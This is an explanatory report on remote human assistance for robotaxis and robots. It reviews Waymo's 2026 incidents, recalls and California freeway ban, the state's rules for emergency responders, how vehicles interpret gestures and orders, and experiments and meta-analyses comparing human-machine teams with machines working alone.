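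| Aurora | Its operators only give advice, and the truck stays in control |
| Tesla | Its letter skips the question |

Aurora's response misses the point of the question, since the Waymo car in Austin was also in control of its own driving. Waymo's letter is dated five weeks after the Austin incident and doesn't mention it. Crash reports to the federal regulator may describe errors by remote drivers, and Waymo and Zoox leave the descriptions in theirs public. But these reports leave out mistakes that end without a crash, such as the one in Austin.

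### Obedience when the goal is in doubt

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, studies disobedience more generally. It models a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but it can learn from past orders. For example, if someone has refused sugar in their tea a hundred times and then asks for it once, the request may be a mistake.

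Milli and colleagues show that when people give mistaken orders, a robot that works out what the person prefers can do better than one that follows every order literally. This advantage depends on a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may disobey a correct order. They therefore suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

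That advice is about goals, and it doesn't carry over to perception. In their model, the robot can see the state of the world and is unsure only about what the person wants. People are usually the best authority on their own preferences, so their orders deserve extra weight. In Austin, nobody disputed the goal of waiting for a loading school bus. The doubt was whether the lights were on, and an operator watching video in Michigan has no special authority on that.

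## Instructions from people at the scene

A remote operator sees the grey shape in the rain only through the taxi's wet cameras. A police officer standing beside the taxi can walk over and nudge the shape with a boot. The officer's opinion is more useful than another look at the same video because it isn't affected by water on a lens. But if the officer answers by waving the taxi forward, the software has to detect the wave through the same wet cameras.

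To follow an instruction from someone beside it, a car has to do four things:

1. Perceive the signal, whether it is an arm, a voice or a row of cones.
2. Recognise it as an instruction. Someone waving at a taxi may only be hailing it.
3. Interpret it, which includes working out how long it applies.
4. Check that this person has the authority to give it.

Published accounts of failures rarely include the car's logs, so it takes some guesswork to tell which step went wrong.

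### Perceiving the signal

In tests described by Tandon and colleagues, image-recognition software correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. The tests used a limited set of standard gestures under controlled conditions. It is unclear how well such software works in smoke or bad weather, or when the person is partly hidden, all of which are common in emergencies.

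If each of the four steps worked 97% of the time and failed independently, the car would follow about 89% of instructions correctly, which would not be enough. Rain could make several steps less reliable at once.

In 2024, a California Assembly committee heard about driverless cars that "drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires". Tandon and colleagues classify this as a perception failure. A car that doesn't detect the edge of an emergency scene can't obey the crew's order to keep out.

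### Recognising an instruction

In early November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 with a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, opening a gap for crews to clear debris or a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

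The car presumably detected the patrol car, since it tried to go round, but treated it as slow traffic rather than an order to stay behind. Checking for obstacles would not have prevented this, because a traffic break is meant to empty the road ahead.

Cones and closure signs are also instructions, left by road workers who may be some distance away. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo had already issued a recall after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

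On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, but also stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

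Under its 2026 regulations, set out in the *Order to Adopt*, the California DMV can restrict a permit immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. It must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem. Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers reports that the recall documents describe eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of November, Waymo's only fix for the closed-lane problem was to keep its cars off freeways.

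Remote assistance is unlikely to prevent mistakes like these, because nothing prompts a car to request help when it identifies a closed lane as open. Neither ABC News nor Hogan mentions a help request.

### Interpreting it

Waymo's other November recall covers intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers describes cars that "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". This wording suggests the cars noticed the signal and stopped, but moved off too soon. Waymo had fixed the fault with a software update before it filed the recall.

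An officer's raised palm usually means "wait until I tell you otherwise". The order still applies when the officer lowers the arm, turns to face other traffic or disappears behind a van. Software that only checks whether a stop signal is visible now would treat the order as over too soon. Hogan also asks what a car should do when it loses sight of the person directing traffic.

Tandon and colleagues' collection includes a 2022 incident in San Francisco in which police stopped a driverless car because its headlights were off at night. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again and put on its hazard lights. This may have been a similar misunderstanding, with the car treating the officer's departure as permission to leave.

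Spoken orders are harder still. Researchers have trained models to connect sentences such as "follow behind the red car" with objects in a scene and plan a path accordingly. But Tandon and colleagues note that this work used simulations or constrained settings, and that real commands can contradict each other or be incomplete. For example, someone behind the car might say "Go!" without saying where.

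### Checking authority in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped sideways across the road while attempting U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video:

| Time in the video | Event |
|---|---|
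| Start | The car is across the road with the ambulance behind it, and a woman's shouts of "Go!" have no effect |
| About 30 s | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 1 min | The officer gets into the driver's seat |
| Almost 2 min | With Waymo's help, the officer has switched off the automated driving and driven the car into a parking garage |

The woman was right that the car needed to move, but she had no authority over it. It is unclear whether the car's software registered her shouts. A car that moved whenever a stranger shouted at it would be easy to misuse, so ignoring her was defensible.

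The officer had authority, but needed about a minute and a half to use it. He followed the procedure in Waymo's training guide for emergency responders, so the delay came from the procedure rather than a mistake. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes, and the police say it had no serious consequences. The ambulance took another route, so the takeover probably came too late to help it.

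### Comparing the channels

People at the scene can reach the car directly, through the company's staff, through a digital notice or by getting into the driver's seat:

| Channel | Time | Needs the car's sensors to read it? | Who has to check authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Under a second in tests | Yes | The car's software |
| Shouted order | No good figures | Yes | The car's software |
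| Phone line or voice link to staff | Up to 30 seconds to reach someone under California's rules, then time to explain | No | The company's staff |
| Digital closure notice | Up to two minutes for the company to direct its fleet | No | The company, mostly in advance |
| Manual takeover | About a minute and a half in Austin | No | The company's staff |

Gestures are the only practical way to give instructions at a junction where an officer directs a new stream of cars every few seconds. They are also the kind of instruction most affected by degraded sensing.

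A phone line or voice link does not depend on the vehicle's sensors, so people at the scene can tell the operator what the sensors show poorly. If the operator sees only a grey blur in the rain, an officer on the line can explain that it is a carrier bag, and the operator can then delete the false obstacle. This works only if someone answers promptly, which Waymo's staff often failed to do during the San Francisco outage.

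Digital notices work best for planned closures. The US Department of Transportation runs the Work Zone Data Exchange, a scheme for publishing lane closures and detours in a form that cars can read. A notice could have warned the three cars about the closure on Route 101 if someone had published it. Tandon and colleagues say coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part. The scheme would be little use for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may last only a few minutes.

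Manual takeover can move a car whose software is stuck, as long as the steering and brakes still work, but it takes a responder away from the emergency. The car must also have a steering wheel and pedals, and California's rules allow vehicles without them if those vehicles meet federal safety standards or have an exemption.

### California's rules for emergency responders

Since 1 July 2026, companies that deploy driverless vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds in California have had to certify that they meet the following requirements, from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

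- Emergency officials can call a dedicated phone line whenever a car is on a public road. Staff who have situation awareness of the car must answer within 30 seconds.
- Officials near the car can also speak to such staff through a two-way voice device, again within 30 seconds.
- The staff can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area on a map, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid that area.
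- If the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to stop or move the car, and the company trains them to do so.

These rules would help most with long phone waits. They would have made less difference in Austin, where the officer was inside the car about 30 seconds after scanning the code. Most of the remaining delay came from switching off the automated driving and moving the car, and the rules set no time limit for those steps.

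The two-minute limit for geofencing requires the company to message its fleet within that time, but doesn't require the cars to have left by then. A car stuck halfway through a U-turn could receive the order to leave but be unable to follow it. The California DMV adopted this wording to match state law, after commenters said an earlier draft went further than the law did.

None of these rules requires the car itself to understand a gesture or a shout. A more general rule covers that indirectly by requiring companies to certify that their software is designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code when responding to road situations.

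When conditions on a heavy driverless truck's approved route require a detour, its human remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from first responders and traffic-control staff. But if the detour conflicts with limits on the truck's height, length or weight, as it would at a bridge too low for the truck, the company must have the truck parked legally while someone checks whether it can use the road.

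### Direct sight and false orders

A traffic officer's signal gives evidence about the road, but it can also change what the car is allowed to do. The operator who answered "No" in the school bus case could not change whether the bus's lights were on. An officer who waves a car through a red light changes which rule applies, and has usually made it safe to go by stopping the cross traffic. An impostor in a reflective jacket can make the same gesture without changing the rule or stopping any traffic.

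The car can therefore check some orders by their effects. If an officer appears to be waving it through a red light, it can check whether the cross traffic has stopped. This helps against impostors and misread gestures, and doesn't require the software to recognise a genuine uniform. This check works poorly when rain hides the cross traffic, and it can't confirm an order to wait, since the road ahead may look clear, as it did behind the traffic break.

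Misread gestures are probably a bigger problem than impostors for now. If the software misreads 3% of gestures, as it did in the tests, and one in a thousand people directing traffic is an impostor (an invented figure), then out of a thousand gestures the car would misread about 30 and get about one from an impostor. The impostor could still do more harm than an average misreading by choosing the most dangerous moment to wave.

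The incidents collected by Tandon and colleagues are consistent with this. One driverless car "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop", but no car in the collection obeyed an impostor. This is weak evidence that impostors are rare, because the collection focuses on cars that stopped badly. Impostors are also less able to misdirect cars that often fail to follow real officers, so the risk may grow as gesture recognition improves.

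Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should separately estimate its confidence that it has read the gesture correctly and its confidence that the person has authority, and pass both estimates to the planner. The planner could then require more certainty for orders that are dangerous to follow by mistake. The car might stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, but enter a junction on red only with high confidence that the person is an officer. Stopping also carries some risk, since a robber could use the same gesture to trap a passenger. A car that has stopped for an unidentified person for more than a few seconds should probably alert an operator.

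False messages sent through a digital channel could do harm on a larger scale. One fake geofencing message might clear every driverless car from a neighbourhood. California's rules offer some protection because an official must notify the company before starting to send such messages. The company then has up to 30 business days to supply the necessary information. Companies must also certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands".

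Passengers can also see the scene directly, and California requires a two-way link through which staff can support them when a car can't function as intended. A passenger who recognises a carrier bag can give the operator information that the cameras can't. But passengers usually want to get moving and have no authority over traffic, so an operator should give more weight to "that's a bag" than to "just drive round it".

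## Experiments comparing teams with machines alone

To measure what a human operator contributes, researchers have to run the same machine in the same conditions with and without the operator. If a car stalled in the rain drives off after an operator sends it a path, it might have left just as soon without help because the rain was about to ease.

### Which comparison to make

Operators' success stories can't replace this comparison. They include every recovery that follows an intervention, even when the robot would have recovered by itself, and they leave out trips that intervention made worse.

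Even a proper comparison can give opposite answers, depending on the baseline. Here are some invented results for the same 100 trips:

| Who does the work | Trips completed |
|---|---|
| A person drives remotely throughout | 80 |
| The machine works alone | 90 |
| The machine works with a person's help | 86 |

The team completes six more trips than the person but four fewer than the machine, so the company would do better without its operators. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for a team that beats both the person and the machine working alone.

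For remote assistance, comparing the team with the machine alone is usually more useful than comparing it with a person alone, because one person can't drive several cars at once. The comparison with a person alone also matters if a company is choosing between a few advisers and a remote driver for every vehicle.

### The 16-mission study

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 search missions with real robots, totalling ten hours. They based the missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. A team scores a point if it identifies an object correctly and reports its position to within five metres.

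Only 12 of the missions compare teams with robots alone. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves, all with an operator. The teams found 16 of 44 items, and the operators drove robots by remote control for less than nine minutes in total. That made the researchers wonder how much they needed the operators.

They ran the 12 comparison missions over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, changing the course each day with fences, barrels and dead ends. Each course held 16 items, and each mission lasted half an hour. Two operators took part, and each completed a pair of missions on every course:

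1. In the first mission, the operator supervised three or four robots and could drive them, set waypoints, mark areas as priorities or leave them alone.
2. In the second, the operator launched the robots on the same course and then could not direct them. The operator still checked every item the robots reported, because their detectors raised many false alarms.

Safety staff followed the robots in both missions and could press an emergency stop. These were the numbers of items found:

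| Pair | Team | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report a total of 81 for robots alone, which seems to include two items that came in after time ran out.

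The teams never found fewer items than the robots alone, but half the pairs were tied, and a single pair accounts for seven of the 11 extra items. In that pair, an added obstacle left a narrow gap. The operator got the robots past it in the team mission, but the robots alone made little progress beyond it. The operator thought afterwards that driving one robot past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough for its software to start generating new tasks.

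Luck may also have played a large part. In the other pair on the same course, the robots alone found 14 items, so two missions without an operator differed by seven items, as much as the largest gain from having one.

If help made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favour the team one time in eight, so the evidence that operators help robots find more items is suggestive at best.

The other measures mostly favour the teams too, except for the time they took to deal with the robots' reports:

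| Measure | Team | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Total ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator looking at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at it to submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The teams' robots travelled 14% further and covered 11% more ground. The safety results differed by a single event, which is too little to support a conclusion.

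The slower reports could matter in a real rescue. In the first pair of missions, the team's robots detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the report until almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it nearly three minutes later. The robots alone took 4 minutes 19 seconds to detect the same mannequin, but the operator submitted their report six minutes earlier than in the team mission.

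Part of this delay comes from the study's design. In the missions without help, the operators were not allowed to correct an item's label or position, so they had less to do for each report. They had also just seen the same course. Robinson and colleagues add that fast reporting was not one of the operators' goals.

In routine conditions, human help made little difference. On the third course, each operator's robots covered about as much ground alone as they did with the operator's help. In the last pair of runs, the robots alone detected all 16 items in 25 minutes 34 seconds, almost four minutes faster than the team.

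### When the operators did harm

The operators' interviews partly explain why intervening doesn't always help. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the software took control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. Another admitted that a bad mood had made them want to intervene more often. An operator who watched the robots work without help thought the paths they chose would leave too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it quickly.

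After watching these missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. But they also saw mistakes they could have prevented. One operator would have moved a Spot robot away from some grass before the robot fell, but wasn't sure how much that would have helped.

The study has other limits. Both operators were experts from the same team, each with about 100 earlier runs, so the results don't show how ordinary operators would do. The missions without help always came second, so the operators already knew the course when they checked the robots' finds. The researchers also placed the radio relays in advance. Otherwise, the robots would have needed a person to decide where to drop them.

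No mission had a person driving all the robots, so the study can't show whether the team did better than both a person alone and the robots alone. Even in the missions counted as robots alone, a person filtered out false alarms. The study therefore measures the value of having a person direct the robots' movements, but doesn't estimate how the robots would do with no person involved.

### Fog in the Subterranean Challenge final

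*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a case much closer to the taxi in the rain. Their Colorado-led team, MARBLE, came third in the final of the Subterranean Challenge in 2021. Its four robots, overseen by one supervisor, had an hour to search for 40 items and scored 18.

The team had designed its robots to work without help. An earlier account, *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), explains that the original plan allowed for very little human interaction, but that field tests revealed situations in which a quick intervention was useful. In the final, after launching the robots, the supervisor took over five times:

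| Reason | Time spent driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | The robot got through and found more items |
| To cross a foggy part of a tunnel | 10 min | The robot got through and found more items |
| To keep a robot away from the exit | 24 s | Probably unnecessary |
| To take a robot down some stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the connection kept dropping |
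| To keep another robot away from the exit | 21 s | Probably unnecessary |

The first two interventions led to eight of the 18 points. According to the text, six came from the fog and two from the corridor, but a table in the same paper swaps the two numbers.

The robot's software couldn't plan a path through the dense fog. It planned from a map built mainly with a laser scanner, and fog can reflect laser light, so the map probably showed obstacles where there were none. The supervisor steered the robot through the fog using video from its camera, which was compressed and less sharp than the picture on board but good enough for steering. The robot then went back to exploring by itself.

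This shows that a person can help a machine with degraded sensing even without an extra sensor. The supervisor used a different sensor from the planner and could recognise fog. If the fog had also hidden the tunnel from the camera, the same intervention would have been risky.

The supervisor also helped to identify items. Five of the 18 points came from objects that the supervisor spotted in the video after the detection software had missed them, and two more came from correcting an item's position. But the supervisor overlooked three other items even though information about them had arrived, which Biggie and colleagues attribute to the workload. The five interventions took 18 minutes of the hour, so the supervisor may have missed some of those items because of the time spent driving.

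There was no matching run without the supervisor, so nobody knows how many points the interventions added. It could be more or fewer than the eight that followed them. Without the interventions, the robot might have turned away from the fog and found other items elsewhere.

### Operator errors at the 2015 Robotics Challenge

Operators had caused far more trouble for their robots six years earlier, in the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Teams had an hour to guide a robot through eight tasks in a mock disaster site, including opening a door, turning a valve and using a drill. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports of what went wrong. All of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay.

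*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that in the second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. The robot also got tangled in debris, which the operators hadn't practised for, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it.

Atkeson and colleagues blame time pressure for many of the errors, but found no evidence that the robots fell because they moved too fast. The pressure seems to have affected the people more than the machines. Their evidence comes from voluntary reports, and teams may not have noticed or admitted every mistake. It also doesn't show that the robots would have done better alone, since much of what went well was due to the operators.

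*NO FALLS, NO RESETS* describes their own team's more cautious approach. When the team's software detected signs that the robot was about to fall, it stopped the movement and let a remote operator take over. During the drill task, for example, the robot nearly pushed itself over, but the software froze it in time for the operator to move it back to a stable position. The robot never fell in the contest, but the team had also chosen not to rush, so we can't tell from this record how much the automatic stop helped.

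These errors date from a time when people directed almost every movement. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the progress of one of the leading teams since 2015, when its operators closely controlled a robot through the eight tasks. The team's current robot can go through doors and sort objects at several stations automatically, in tens of seconds. An operator who gives fewer commands has fewer chances to give a wrong one, although each remaining command may matter more.

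### Prompts to revise drone schedules

A person can also make a team worse by revising its plans too often. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, using a simulation in which one operator supervised several unmanned vehicles. The software regularly prompted the operator to consider a new schedule. More frequent prompts could increase the operator's workload and lower the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and made frequent changes of their own did worse.

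Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, added a comparison with the planner alone, apparently using the same sessions. The operator supervised three aircraft and a boat that had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The planner had a new schedule ready every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept it, change it or add areas to search.

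For the baseline, one person accepted every schedule the planner proposed, usually within half a second, and never added a search. This comes close to removing the person while keeping the rest of the system the same. The results depended on the task:

- Operators who worked with the planner found at least 20% more targets than the planner alone at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more.
- They searched up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but made no significant difference at 120 seconds.
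- They made no measurable difference to tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which the software already did well.

This pattern makes sense because the planner looked only a few steps ahead when searching, so a person could notice that the vehicles had neglected a distant area and send one there. Tracking several moving targets required fast calculation, and the person had little to add.

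However, Cummings and colleagues based the 50% figure on only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instructions on when to consider new schedules. These nine had also performed significantly better than the rest. The result therefore shows what a cooperative operator can add, but probably overstates what an average one would.

Even these nine searched less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds. The planner alone also searched less when it replanned more often, because the vehicles searched only in their spare time and frequent replanning gave them other tasks sooner. The nine were busy for only 44% of the session on average, and their workload did not differ significantly between the prompting rates, so distraction may not be the main reason they did worse with frequent prompts.

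The best rate of prompting also depends on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) let operators choose how often the software prompted them. More replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A designer who measured only one of these outcomes would misjudge how often to interrupt people.

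### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

The robot experiments are small, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI in other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined such results in a meta-analysis by converting them to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

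Their 2024 analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each with results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The two analyses share almost no experiments but agree closely:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
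|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people do better, but the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means the average team would beat only about 41% of the better performer's solo scores.

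The average hides a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, teams gained 0.46 over the better of the two when the person was better alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. With the hotel reviews, people were close to guessing, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

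In the newer analysis, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, although a second AI system checked more. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages don't predict what would happen in any particular job. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the machine. Operators' success stories also lack this comparison.

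### Why a stalled robot is different

Most of these experiments differ from remote assistance in important ways, so they are not enough to conclude that operators make good machines worse. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as classifying a picture. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but when a driverless taxi stalls, the software usually makes that decision.

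The 2024 analysis also leaves out tasks that the human or the AI can't do alone, because it needs a score for each. This excludes cases like a stalled robot, which makes no progress alone while it is stuck, so there is more to gain than in a task where the AI already gives a usable answer every time.

The person in a typical classification experiment also judges every case, including the easy ones, whereas an operator who answers help requests deals only with the cases the machine selects. Suppose the software completes 970 of 1,000 trips and stalls on the other 30. If operators resolve 20 of those stalls, the total rises to 990, even if they would be worse than the software at driving whole trips. But if they also step into 200 trips that were going well and cause 10% of them to fail, the 20 lost trips cancel the gain.

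This division of work may explain why remote assistance can succeed where other teams fail. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. The 2026 analysis has more data and links dividing the work with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish cause and effect, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

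As driving software improves, it will outperform human operators in more situations. The meta-analyses' results for classification suggest that if operators can overrule the software in those situations, they will sometimes make its decisions worse.

### What a test in fog would need

None of these robot experiments compares human help in clear air and with working sensors to human help in fog, smoke or dust, or after a sensor has failed. Team MARBLE's ten minutes in the tunnel are a single case, with no matching run to compare. The 16-mission study included some dark areas, but the researchers didn't vary how well the robots could see. Every outdoor session in the later CSIRO alert study had an operator, so those sessions can't show what the robot would have done alone.

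A better test would send the same robots through the same course in clear air and in fog, with and without an operator, in random order. If an operator raised the number of items found from 15 to 16 in clear air and from 7 to 12 in fog, the help would be worth one item in clear air and five in fog. If the fog blinded the operator too, the gain in fog might be close to zero. The researchers could also give some operators a view from another sensor, to separate the value of human judgment from the value of a better picture.

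Such a test would need many runs. If the gain and variation were the same as in the six Brisbane pairs, it would take about 20 pairs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in just one kind of weather.

Robotaxi companies could get much larger samples from their normal operations. When a car sends a request for help while parked safely away from traffic, the company could randomly delay some answers by 30 seconds and count how many cars set off by themselves. It would learn how often the operator's answer made a difference, in rain as well as in clear weather. It couldn't safely do the same with a taxi stopped in a live lane, where the answer matters most.
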